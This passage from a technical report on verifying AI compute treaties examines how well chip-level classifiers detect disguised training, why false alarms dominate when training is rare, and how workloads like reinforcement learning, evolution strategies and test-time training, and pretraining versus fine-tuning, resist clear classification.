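The more informative test withheld one family of disguises at a time, as if an operator had invented it in secret. The average detection rate was 95.2% across the families designed without inside knowledge of the classifier. Including two families whose design exploited an earlier version of the classifier, which were caught 43% and 87% of the time, lowered the average to 92.2%. Gargiulo and Kulp give the overall average as 98.2%, but that is the accuracy across all the recordings. Disguises that used several chips were the easiest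 to detect, with rates of at least 99.6%. This matters because any large training run needs many chips, although none of these tests used more than eight.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces of training under their four disguises. The detection rate for the hardest of the four depended heavily on what the classifier had learned from. The ranges below reflect differences among the 17 models.

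| Examples the classifier learned from | Hardest disguise caught | With an added test for the optimizer update |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised work only | 30–74% | 90–100% |
| Undisguised work and the other three disguises | 48–88% | 98–100% |
| All four disguises, but not the model in question | 86–100% | 100% |

The added test raised no new false alarms on Gargiulo and Kulp's undisguised recordings because they set its threshold to ensure that. When they set the threshold on some of the recordings and checked it on the rest, the test did raise new false alarms.

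In each study, the same two people designed both the disguises and the detector. The results are good evidence that a classifier can generalise from some disguises to broadly similar ones, but weaker evidence about how it would perform against a well-funded opponent, who could spend years on the problem and try methods that neither pair considered. Rahman and Tajdari, for instance, worked only within PyTorch and did not test disguises that rely on custom kernels.

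### Few training chips among many

A classifier's error rates don't reveal how many of its flags are correct. That also depends on how common training is among the chips under inspection. If p is the share of chips that are training, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p)).

If ten of 100,000 chips are training, then at Rahman and Tajdari's rates the classifier would flag 98.9% of the training chips, or about ten, in a single 30-second window. It would also flag 3.06% of the other 99,990, or about 3,060. An inspector who picked one of the flagged chips at random would have roughly a 1 in 300 chance of finding training.

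| Chips training, out of 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3,060 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 9,890 | 2,754 | 78% |
| 50,000 | 49,450 | 1,530 | 97% |

The last row is close to the experiment's conditions. Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.39% of their classifier's flags were correct, but their error rates imply that slightly over half of the test windows were training. In a data centre that mainly serves customers, the same classifier could have the same error rates on each chip and still produce mostly false flags.

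The problem is smaller for the largest runs, which use thousands of chips. But even ten chips matter under a strict rule, because ten H100s working together at full speed would pass 10^22 FLOP, the draft treaty's monitoring threshold, in about 12 days.

Software that detects intrusions into computer systems has the same problem. Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms limit its usefulness more than missed attacks do. Intrusions are so rare among ordinary events that, on Axelsson's assumptions, the software would need a false-alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000. In the example with ten training chips, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3.06% to about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, for half of the flags to be correct.

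A regulator could get closer to that rate by demanding stronger evidence before raising a flag. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier outputs a probability of training, so the threshold is easy to raise, but doing so would mean missing more training. The existing data could not confirm a rate as low as 1 in 10,000, however. As a rule of thumb, if a classifier makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Rahman and Tajdari had 537 non-training runs, so even with no false alarms, they could only have shown that the rate was probably below 0.6%. Confirming 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 non-training runs with no false alarms, and those runs would have to be representative of real data centre work.

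### Whether watching for longer helps

A regulator could reduce false flags by observing each chip for ten windows, or five minutes, and flagging it only if at least five windows look like training. If errors in different windows are independent, this test would wrongly flag a chip that isn't training about 6 times in a million. On average, it would flag fewer than one of the 99,990 such chips, and it would almost certainly catch all ten training chips.

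Suppose instead that the errors depend on the workload. The classifier might always mistake the jobs on 3.06% of the honest chips for training and never be wrong about the rest. Each chip then gets the same result in every window, so the regulator has the same 3,060 false flags after a month as after five minutes. A real classifier falls somewhere between these cases.

The evidence suggests that many errors recur. Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% even when they lengthened the windows to two minutes. More direct evidence comes from Kimpson, who ran two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. The first had learned only from undisguised work, and the second had also learned from disguised training. The second flagged every window in which the chip was processing prompts, although this was ordinary inference, so observing that job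 for longer would not have corrected the error. The first flagged only 2.4% of the same windows, but it completely missed one run of disguised training that the second caught.

Differences in equipment may explain part of the failure. Kimpson's recordings had a lower sampling rate, and the model was tiny by current standards, with 168 million weights. But the failure occurred on prompt-reading, the one form of language-model inference that Gargiulo and Kulp had included, and a verifier could not have told from either classifier which of the two to trust.

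Kimpson also measured how often a classifier would raise false alarms. The classifier had been trained on the same chip and on examples of the same honest work, which should have made its task easier. Even with the three-of-five alarm rule, it raised three alarms in about half an hour of honest text generation, or roughly six an hour from one chip. It had wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of individual windows of this work. If those errors had been independent, the expected number of alarms in half an hour would have been about 0.06. But the windows overlapped by four seconds out of five, so one unusual moment could affect several of them. Half an hour is too short to establish the true rate, but the result illustrates why a designer cannot estimate false alarms by multiplying the error rates of individual windows.

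A verifier can at least learn from errors that recur. Once an inspector has established that a flagged job is legitimate, the verifier can give the classifier examples of it. When Kimpson's own classifier had examples of prompt-reading, it flagged only 4% of prompt-reading windows. But the classifier is then more likely to miss training that produces similar readings.

Requiring a second type of measurement to agree with the first would cut the 3,060 false flags to about 94, if both had the same false-alarm rate and their errors were independent. Scher and Thiergart expect verification to depend on combining several imperfect mechanisms. But two instruments that both rely on power may well misclassify the same jobs, so pairing an external current probe with a log of kernels would be more effective than pairing it with the chip's own sensors.

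Longer observation could also reveal patterns that short tests can't. For example, a month of readings could show whether a chip's load follows customer demand, but none of these studies tested this. Rahman and Tajdari's runs lasted less than three minutes on average.

### What the tests left out

All of the models were smaller than the largest ones that companies train. Gargiulo and Kulp stopped at 21 billion weights. Rahman and Tajdari ran inference on a model with 671 billion weights but trained none larger than 70 billion. No study measured training across several servers. Larger jobs may be easier to recognise, as Rahman and Tajdari expect, because the chips have to exchange so much data, but each chip also holds a smaller part of the model and spends its time differently. Their results with eight chips are encouraging but do not settle whether training can be recognised at larger scales.

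Every chip in these tests came from Nvidia. A treaty would also have to cover Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and accelerators from AMD and Huawei, which have different sensors, memory systems and software. Rahman and Tajdari's transfer results show that a classifier can work on a new generation of chips from the same manufacturer. A classifier for TPUs would probably need recordings from TPUs, and perhaps different features.

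The gaps in the honest workloads tested are more serious, because they affect the false-alarm rate, which already limits the usefulness of these classifiers. Rahman and Tajdari did not test data processing, predictive analytics, or a server that answers many users at once, which is how companies normally run large models. Such a server mixes prompt-reading and text generation in proportions that vary from minute to minute, so its false-alarm rate could be higher or lower than 3.06%.

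The false-alarm rate in a data centre could differ greatly from 3.06%, which is an average over the jobs that two researchers chose to run. A single job in a data centre may occupy thousands of chips, so the rate there could be ten times higher if the classifier misread the most popular model of the day, or close to zero if it misread only rare scientific programs. Reliably labelled recordings from working data centres would do more to resolve this than further improvements to the classifier.

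### A classifier that both sides can inspect

Rahman and Tajdari's lowest detection rates came from a round in which they gave the evader full access to the classifier. They call this "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its software. The comparison is reasonable for a cloud company that monitors its customers, since the company can keep its classifier private.

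When states distrust each other, the operator may get the classifier without stealing it. A government would be reluctant to accept a rival's sealed device in its data centres, because the device might spy on the work or sabotage it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore suggests that all parties use the same simple, open-source designs and check them together. The inspected side can then run the classifier on its own chips as often as it likes, so the situation Rahman and Tajdari treat as the worst case becomes normal.

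The detection rates of 43% and 87% may be too optimistic for this situation. They were measured after the classifier had been retrained in response to the evader's move, using examples of the other disguises from the same round. Before the retraining, up to 94% of the disguised work in that round escaped detection. If both sides must approve each new version of the classifier before it comes into use, the operator can study that version too and always adapt its disguises to it.

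The verifier could publish the method but keep the sampling times secret. It could draw the times at random, give the operator an encrypted list in advance and release the key afterwards, so the operator could confirm that the verifier had not chosen the times to spy on a particular job. Because the operator would not know when a measurement was coming, it would have to disguise the training all the time and accept the full slowdown. If each check had an independent 43% chance of catching the training, five checks would catch it at least once about 94% of the time, but at Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate they would also wrongly flag a chip that was not training about 14% of the time.

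Secret timing is most useful when a verifier can take only occasional measurements, as with a portable probe. It adds nothing to a governor that measures its chip continuously. It also fails against a disguise that works at every moment, and an operator would try to find one by testing candidates on its own copy of the classifier. The calculation above treats the checks as independent, which would then be wrong because the same disguise would defeat all of them.

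A public classifier can still be valuable if every disguise that defeats it makes training much slower. It would then rely on the physical work of training, which an operator can't avoid by reading the classifier's code. To test this, researchers would have to give capable opponents the finished classifier and measure how much defeating it slows their training. Rahman and Tajdari propose further rounds of such testing and leave open whether an opponent with full access can always defeat the classifier.

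## Computations that are hard to class as training or inference

The researchers who tested these classifiers knew the right label for every recording because they had set up each job as training or as something else. Some common AI workloads have no obvious label, and the choice of label can decide whether a rule applies. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing compute thresholds and found that all attach duties only to training compute.

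The working definition so far has been that training changes a model's weights so that the model performs better. A governor needs something more specific to test for, and there are at least three candidates:

- Operations: the chip is training if it runs a backward pass.
- Local effect: the chip is training if its own calculations change a model's stored weights. Loading a finished model does not count.
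- Role: the chip is training if its results help to improve some model, on this chip or elsewhere.

The three definitions give the same answer for an ordinary training step on one chip but different answers for the workloads below, all of which come from published machine learning research.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning alternates between generating answers, often 16 per prompt, and using their scores to update the weights. Only the updates need a backward pass.

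Generation takes up most of the time. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this share on models with 32 billion weights. With answers limited to 16,000 tokens, generation took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%. *DORA* (2026) gives a lower range of 50% to 80%.

Generation's share of the operations is much smaller. Generating a token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes another 6N, so generation accounts for a quarter of the total if the developer trains once on every token. Generation takes so long because it is memory-bound and because chips that finish early wait for the longest answer. In one case that He and colleagues recorded, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase. A rule that ignored generation would miss about a quarter of the FLOP but most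 of the chip time.

*CTRL* (2026) compares three ways to arrange generating and updating across chips: all chips alternate between the two jobs, each job has its own group of chips, or, in the paper's own shared design, every chip keeps both programs. On four H100s, the chips were active 83% of the time when split two and two, compared with 96% in the shared design. By the operations definition, all four chips are training in the shared design but only two are in the split one, although both systems produce the same kind of model.

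Separate groups of chips are common in large systems. *RolloutPipe* (2026) describes them as the modern design, and He and colleagues have used them on more than a thousand GPUs. *LlamaRL* (2025) treats the share of chips that update the weights as a quantity to tune for speed. The result from a governor that looks only for backward passes would thus depend on how engineers divided the work among the chips.

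A rule meant to limit the computation behind a model would presumably have to include generation, since the developer can't improve the model this way without it. The European Commission's guidelines support this reading. Under them, a provider should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but may leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores the answers.

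### Data for a later model

A developer may use one model to write text and later train another model on it, as in distillation. The chip that produces the text does ordinary inference, and the training may happen months later in another building.

The European Commission counts forward passes that generate synthetic training data as training compute if the data is not public. This includes passes for samples the developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission does not count compute for publicly accessible synthetic data or for failed data-generation experiments that produce nothing usable.

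The same 100 samples can therefore count in full or not at all, depending on whether the developer later uses them, publishes them or abandons the experiment. The developer may still be undecided when the chip finishes the job, and then even a complete record of the chip's activity would not be enough to class the work.

Experts also disagree about how much earlier compute to count toward a model's training. When a smaller model is distilled from a larger one, the Commission's guidelines don't require counting the compute that trained the larger model, but Aguirre would include it.

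### Training by forward passes alone

A backward pass is an efficient way to find out how to improve the weights, but software can also change all the weights slightly at random, test the model, and move the weights in whichever direction gave better results.

In 2023 Malladi, Gao and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, applied this idea to large language models with a method called MeZO. Let w be the weights, z a list of random numbers with one entry per weight, s a small step size and L the model's error. Two forward passes give an estimate of the slope in the direction z:

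g = (L(w + s × z) − L(w − s × z)) / 2s

The software then sets

new w = w − η × g × z,

where η is the learning rate, as in the ordinary update. The chip doesn't have to store gradients or save activations for a backward pass. It doesn't have to store z either, because it can generate the same random numbers again from a short seed. Fine-tuning with MeZO therefore takes about as much memory as inference, up to 12 times less than ordinary fine-tuning in Malladi and colleagues' tests.

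The MeZO paper reported results comparable to ordinary fine-tuning on several tasks, but later comparisons are less favourable. In tests with a small language model in *AdaMeZO* (2026), MeZO averaged 64.8 points, while gradient-based training averaged 73.0 but used at least four times the memory. According to *FZOO* (2025), methods like MeZO usually need tens of times more steps.

Evolution strategies test many random changes before each update. The software makes N altered copies of the model, scores each one and combines the changes according to their scores:

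new w = w + (α/N) × (R₁z₁ + R₂z₂ + … + R_N z_N)

Here α sets the size of the update, and R₁ to R_N are the scores after the software has subtracted their average and divided by their spread. Changes that scored above average therefore get a positive weight, and those that scored below average get a negative one. Because the method needs only one score per copy, it suits the tasks for which developers use reinforcement learning.

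In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained models on an arithmetic puzzle, using 30 copies of the model per step. A model with 7 billion weights improved from 31.2% to 66.8% accuracy, while reinforcement learning brought it to between 52.8% and 55.1%.

*Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison on mathematics problems, using a model with 4 billion weights that could search for information and run code.

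| Method | Accuracy on validation problems | Estimated GPU-hours | Smallest tested hardware that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.2% | – | – |
| Gradient-based reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 79 | Eight 48 GB GPUs |
| Standard evolution strategy | 91.7% | 481 | One 24 GB GPU |
| Wang and colleagues' improved version | 88.0% | 69 | One 24 GB GPU |

The standard evolution strategy needed six times as many GPU-hours as gradient-based training because it took 112 steps instead of 16, though each step used slightly fewer GPU-hours. The improved version, which changes only a quarter of the weights in each copy, removed most of this disadvantage.

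It is less clear how well these methods preserve a model's other abilities. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites a study in which evolution strategies made small models forget more than reinforcement learning did. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls one such result hard to interpret because it came from a single model, training task and benchmark.

Pretraining without gradients still takes far more compute than pretraining with them. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model from scratch without gradients. It predicted text somewhat better than a gradient-trained model with the same number of layers, but training it took around 180 times as many GPU-hours. At that ratio, a 90-day run would take about 44 years on the same chips. The method is much more practical for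 improving existing models. In twelve hours on 32 GPUs, Sarkar and colleagues raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to 30%.

This work would look little like ordinary training to a governor. Sarkar and colleagues make each altered copy by adding the product of two thin matrices to the original weights, as LoRA does. Testing many copies at once is nearly the same calculation as serving many customers who each have their own LoRA adapter, and it runs at the same speed. The chips exchange only scores, not gradients. Rahman and Tajdari's argument that training needs extra energy per token also does not apply here, because it depends on the backward pass, which this method does not use.

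However, the weight update remains. In the version with the thinnest matrices, the software computes the update as a matrix multiplication whose result has the same shape as the weights, then adds it to them. A governor that follows buffers could detect this, so the local-effect definition would class the work correctly. The governor would have to compare the weights before and after a complete step, because Qiu and colleagues' program also changes the stored weights for each test and then restores them.

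### Models that learn while they answer

Test-time training is a way to handle long documents. The model stores information about the document in some of its weights instead of keeping a cache that grows with every token.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) introduces the idea with a simple example. The model predicts each token of the user's text, compares the prediction with the actual token and updates its weights by the ordinary training rule. After reading the text, it answers with the updated weights. This would count as training under both the operations and local-effect definitions.

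A regulator would probably want to class weight updates made while a model is in use as inference, provided that the changes don't last. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "fast weights", which belong to one text, from "slow" parameters, which stay fixed during use. If the software deletes the fast weights after each conversation, every user starts with the same model. If the operator keeps the changes and gives the next user the improved model, the process is hard to distinguish from fine-tuning. A governor could store a hash of the weights at the start of each conversation and check afterward whether the weights match it again, but it would miss changes that the operator saved elsewhere before restoring the original weights.

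The European Commission's guidelines can support either answer on whether learning during use counts as training. They quote a passage of the AI Act that covers methods for improving a model "prior to deployment", which suggests that such learning does not count. But they also say that providers should include any compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters.

A service that ran a full training step on every token its users submitted to an 8-billion-weight model would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 2 trillion tokens. That is the draft treaty's limit for further training of an existing model, and the service could reach it even if it discarded every update by the end of the conversation. Practical methods update only part of the model, so they would take longer to reach the limit.

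Some versions have no conventional backward pass either. In *MoNe* (2026), each layer computes a gradient from its own activations and passes nothing back to the other layers. After the model has read the prompt, *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) solves an equation for the entire weight change, so it needs no gradient steps.

It can even be unclear which stored numbers are weights. According to *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 language models contain layers that store information about earlier tokens in a matrix S. In its basic form, the update for a new token is

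new S = S − β × (Sk − v)kᵀ,

where k is a label for the information, v is the information itself and β sets the size of the change. The term in brackets is the error when the layer tries to recover v from k. Multiplied by kᵀ, it is exactly the gradient of half the squared error with respect to S.

The layer therefore takes a gradient step for each token, although engineers usually call S a memory state rather than a set of weights. The same paper cites proofs that some forms of test-time training are mathematically a version of this kind of layer. A rule based on local effect would need to specify which stored numbers it covers, or it could class ordinary use of these models as training.

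### Gradients without a lasting update

Researchers also compute gradients to study a model without changing it. To find out which words in a prompt influenced an answer, they can run the backward pass to the input and measure how sensitive the answer is to each word. This requires the gradients passed between layers but not those of the weights, so it takes about 4N FLOP per token. Tracing an answer to particular training examples may also require weight gradients, which brings the total to 6N, the same as ordinary training.

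The operations definition would class all of this as training. The European Commission excludes diagnostic work, such as evaluations and tests for dangerous behaviour, if it does nothing to improve the model. The local-effect definition also excludes it, because the weights stay the same.

The local-effect definition can miss training when gradients leave the chip. A chip that computes weight gradients and sends them away could be contributing to a research project or to a training run in which another chip applies the update. Its own calculations change no stored weights in either case, so neither would count as training under this definition.

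Sometimes a chip runs complete training steps and the software discards the updates. Engineers may do this to measure the speed of new hardware. Developers also discard updates when a run becomes unstable and they return to an earlier saved version of the model.

Kimpson recorded a fine-tuning run that discarded every update. The study's detector compares the current a chip draws with recordings of permitted work and flags anything unlike them. It flagged every window of the run, as it did when the software kept the updates. Kimpson concludes that an alarm doesn't establish that anyone has trained a model.

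This result is weaker evidence of whether the two kinds of run can be told apart, because the detector wasn't designed to detect training in particular and was also in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. A detector designed to find discarded updates might do better, but the difference in current could be very small. If software discards an update by copying the old weights back, the copy takes well under a millisecond for a model as small as Kimpson's, and the rest of the step is the same.

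Whether a rule should count discarded training steps depends on the rule's purpose. These steps don't improve the model, but the developer may learn from them how to train a better one. The Commission excludes compute that helps only through what people learn from it, but its list of exclusions does not include steps that a developer undoes partway through a successful run.

### Where each definition fails

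The last column of this table is a judgement about what a limit on training compute would be meant to achieve. Regulators could reasonably disagree with some of the entries.

| Work on the chip | Backward pass? | Own calculations change stored weights? | Helps to improve some model? | Should a limit count it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating answers for reinforcement learning | No | No | Yes | Yes |
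| Generating data for a later model | No | No | Yes | Yes, if someone uses it |
| Evolution strategies | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test-time training, with changes deleted afterwards | Usually | Yes | Only during one conversation | Probably not |
| Gradients for interpretability | Yes | No | Not directly | No |
| Training steps with discarded updates | Yes | Not permanently | No | Probably not |

The operations definition misclassifies all six cases, except for versions of test-time training that have no backward pass. It is still useful because it works for ordinary training and inference. The local-effect definition misclassifies test-time training and both kinds of generation. It classifies discarded updates correctly only if the governor observes the chip long enough to see that the changes did not last.

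Role fits the last column best because the two criteria are nearly the same. Its main problem is breadth. A company may use conversations with customers as training data, and an interpretability study may lead engineers to correct a flaw in the next model. If every computation that contributed in some way to a model counted as training, the term would cover much of what an AI company does. One way to draw a boundary is to exclude lessons learned by people, as the Commission does, but nothing on a chip indicates how people will use its results.

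### How much of the role a chip can observe

Reinforcement learning leaves some evidence on the chips that only generate answers, because they must keep receiving new weights. In He and colleagues' system, these chips load the latest weights before starting their share of each step. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. He and colleagues describe one run that lasted at least 320 steps.

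A chip that serves customers also loads different weights when the operator switches models. If the operator alternates between a few models, a governor that stores hashes of the weights will see the same hashes repeatedly. In reinforcement learning, each version of the weights is new but differs only slightly from the one before, because current algorithms limit the size of each update.

The text also contains clues. The same prompt appears many times in a group and returns in later rounds, and He and colleagues found that 75% to 95% of the tokens in an answer could be reused from the model's previous answer to that prompt. Repeated prompts alone are weaker evidence, because evaluations use them too. Wang and colleagues, for example, sampled 32 answers to each question in some of their tests. A chip that evaluates successive versions of a model during training would also receive new weights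 regularly, though less often than one that generates answers for every training step.

A governor would need access to the chip's memory or unencrypted traffic to use these clues. The clues also depend on how developers currently build these systems. In *DORA*, for example, several versions of the model generate answers at the same time, so a governor could not rely on all the chips in a run switching to new weights together.

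Synthetic data leaves much less evidence, because the chip generating it needs nothing back from the model later trained on it. A governor might detect that the text went to a storage server instead of to customers, but so would a company's summaries of its own archives. The first chip's record alone would not be enough to connect the two jobs, but a verifier could compare it with the record from the chip that later trains on the text, which has the text in memory.

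## Telling pretraining from fine-tuning

A governor that detects training on its chip may still need to distinguish pretraining from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights can run the same kernels, on matrices of the same shapes, as pretraining that model. The two differ in the weights' starting values, the data that has shaped them and the amount of computation already used to train them. Most of this history precedes the steps that a governor observes, and it often took place on other chips.

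### The same step with a different past

With the Adam optimizer, a training step has the form

(new weights, new averages) = step(weights, averages, batch, learning rate),

where the averages are the optimizer's two running averages for each weight. A job that starts from random weights and a job that starts from a finished model put different numbers into this calculation. But the shapes of the matrices depend on the model's architecture and the batch, and software normally picks its kernels by shape and number format, not by the values inside. Both jobs can therefore leave the same kernel log.

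The operation count can be the same too. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the computation in one step of full fine-tuning. Its inputs are batch size, text length, number of layers, layer dimensions and vocabulary size. None of these depends on how long the model has already trained, so the formula works equally well for pretraining. The paper's dataset contains 1,788 fine-tuning runs, which Wang and colleagues use to represent training in general because fine-tuning keeps the usual sequence of forward pass, backward pass and update.

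Only the first step of pretraining starts from random weights. Every later step further trains a partly trained model, just as fine-tuning further trains a finished one.

### Why a rule may need the difference

Under the EU's AI Act, the difference between pretraining and fine-tuning can determine which company is responsible for a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe a "large pre-training run" as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds a model's general capabilities. This definition depends on the run's purpose and its place in the model's development. The guidelines treat anything the same provider later does to the model as part of that model's lifecycle.

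A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot be expected to know that figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

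The main test is relative because training on the same extra data takes more compute when the model is larger, so a fixed threshold would treat the same modification more strictly on a larger model. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects modifiers to pass the test only in exceptional cases, and it limits their documentation duties to the modification itself. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

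The distinction also matters for the draft treaty, because its limits for new and existing models differ tenfold. It hardly matters for the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, because pretraining and fine-tuning both count toward the total, as does the compute that produced any existing weights a developer starts from. A governor applying that threshold would need the amount of compute already used to produce the weights.

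### Clues in the weights

The most direct local clue is the state of the weights when a job begins. Software usually draws the starting weights at random from a distribution with a small spread, and training then adds structure that chance would not produce. A governor could look for this structure in a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. If a square matrix has D rows and its entries are independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, its largest singular value is close to

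2 × σ × √D.

If a square weight matrix has 4,096 rows and its entries are random with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.02, its largest singular value is about 2.56. After training, some singular values are typically well above the range expected from chance.

If the operator discloses the seed, the short number from which the software generated the random weights, a verifier can regenerate the weights and compare their hash with the one the governor recorded. A match establishes the exact starting point, which makes it stronger evidence than a statistical test showing only that the weights look random.

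Either test requires the governor to read the chip's memory, the most sensitive part of the local record, before the first update. Chips that join the run later load a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, as do the original chips when they restart after a hardware failure. In a run that lasts months, nearly all the work takes place when no chip holds the starting weights.

Random weights also don't prove that a large pretraining run has begun, because many small experiments start the same way. Fine-tuning can introduce random weights too. In the usual form of LoRA, one of the two thin matrices starts with random values and the other with zeros. A developer who turns a language model into a classifier may add a new output layer with random weights.

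A governor might also infer from the incoming traffic whether the chip is resuming an interrupted run or starting a new stage. To resume a run exactly, the software must load the optimizer's two averages from the checkpoint as well as the weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, the 32-bit weights and both averages take up 96 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for 16-bit weights alone. This doesn't establish whether the chip is pretraining or fine-tuning, because the interrupted run could have been fine-tuning and the new stage could be more pretraining on different data.

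### Loss and learning rate

The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is most informative at the start of training. An untrained language model gives every token about the same probability, so its loss is the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 11.8 for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. A large trained model reaches around 2 on ordinary web text.

Most of the drop in loss comes early in training. In Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law for models of the best size for their compute, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 11%. A loss of 2.1 could therefore come from the middle of one pretraining run, the end of another or the start of a fine-tuning job. A low loss may also reflect an easy dataset instead of long training, since repetitive text or computer code is easier to predict than varied prose.

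Developers usually choose a lower learning rate for fine-tuning than for pretraining, because large updates could damage what the model has already learned. Wang and colleagues use a rate of 2 × 10^-5 by default. One of the models they fine-tune is the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which Meta pretrained at a peak rate of 3 × 10^-4, fifteen times as high. A detailed kernel log could contain the rate, because the software normally passes it to the optimizer kernel.

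However, developers also lower the learning rate during pretraining. Meta reduced Llama 2's learning rate to a tenth of its peak by the end of the run, or 3 × 10^-5, which is close to the fine-tuning rate. A governor that recorded the entire schedule could detect the long decline, but one on a chip that joined the run near its end would record only the low rates.

### Duration and power

A typical small fine-tuning job is far shorter than a pretraining run. The instruction dataset in *LLM-PowerTrace* has at most 52,000 examples, or about 53 million tokens at the default length of 1,024 tokens per example. One pass with an 8-billion-weight model takes about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, or 43 minutes on one H100 at full speed. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 23 years at the same speed.

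But developers spread pretraining over many chips. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would finish those 23 years of work in about 20 hours, and a fine-tuning job on a few chips can easily last longer than that. Duration on one chip is useful only if the governor also has data on how many chips are taking part and for how long.

Some power models treat the two stages differently. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* assumes that power cycles 0.5 to 1.5 times a second in pretraining and 0.3 to 0.7 times a second in fine-tuning. It also assumes that power falls by about 30% in the quiet part of a pretraining cycle and by about 80% in fine-tuning. The paper bases these assumptions on earlier measurements and uses them to study the electricity grid. It did not test whether they could be used to tell the stages apart, and the two frequency ranges overlap. The paper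 attributes some of the differences to fine-tuning's use of fewer GPUs and smaller batches, so a fine-tuning job as large as a pretraining run might not show them.

Measurements of a real fine-tuning job support this doubt. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded power use while a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model was fine-tuned on several servers. The job alternated between computation and communication, as expected when many chips train in step, and the power fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of servers.

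### Adapters

Adapter methods such as LoRA provide the clearest local evidence of fine-tuning. A governor that can follow buffers would detect that most of the weights never change and that only the small added matrices have gradients and optimizer averages. Freezing most of a model rarely makes sense unless the frozen part has already been trained, so this pattern strongly suggests that the run started from an existing model.

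A LoRA step also takes fewer operations than a full training step. Let L be the forward-pass computation in layers with weights and A the computation in attention, which multiplies intermediate results with each other rather than with weights. In Wang and colleagues' formulas, a full training step takes 3L + 3A, while a LoRA step takes 2L + 3A plus a little for the adapter. LoRA therefore saves about a third only on short texts. When texts are long enough for A to equal L, the saving falls to a sixth.

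QLoRA, a variant of LoRA, stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each. The chip has to convert them to a more precise format before multiplying with them, so the log would also contain conversion kernels alongside a backward pass.

An adapter suggests fine-tuning, but the absence of one doesn't suggest pretraining, because developers also fine-tune all the weights of a model. Even an adapter isn't proof of fine-tuning, because some research methods pretrain largely through low-rank updates, though ordinary large runs don't use these methods.

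### No direct test so far

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a single chip's record can separate pretraining from fine-tuning. Gargiulo and Kulp made all their training recordings while further training one of 17 existing models. Rahman and Tajdari labeled image classifiers, language models, fine-tuning of BERT and LoRA all as "training". Kimpson recorded full fine-tuning and LoRA, but the detector flags undeclared work without identifying its kind. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulated pretraining and fine-tuning with different settings, but the task was to detect when a large training run had replaced inference. Small fine-tuning jobs ran in the background both during the large training run and during inference.

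The similarity helps with detecting training in general. A classifier trained on full fine-tuning should also detect pretraining of the same model with the same batch size, because the steps are the same. It is less clear that the classifier would detect a large pretraining run spread over thousands of chips, which none of these experiments recorded.

A direct test would need only two training runs on the same chip, with the same model, text, batch size and software. Researchers could start one run from random weights and the other from a checkpoint, then compare the recordings. Kimpson and colleagues found that the values in a matrix affect the energy per operation, so the power readings might differ slightly. Any difference would probably fade as the model trained from random weights learned.

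### When developers' labels overlap

Even with a full history, people may not agree on what to call a training stage. Many developers now train a model in several stages before post-training begins. For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI trained on about 6 trillion tokens in a stage it called pretraining, then on 100 billion selected tokens in "midtraining", and then on longer texts in "long-context extension". In August 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek called similar training on long texts "continued pretraining" when it trained its V3 model on another 840 billion tokens to make V3.1.

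Both companies' later stages are fine-tuning if that means any further training of an existing model, but they are closer to pretraining if that means broad training that builds general capabilities. If a rule used either word without defining it, developers would be tempted to choose the more convenient one.

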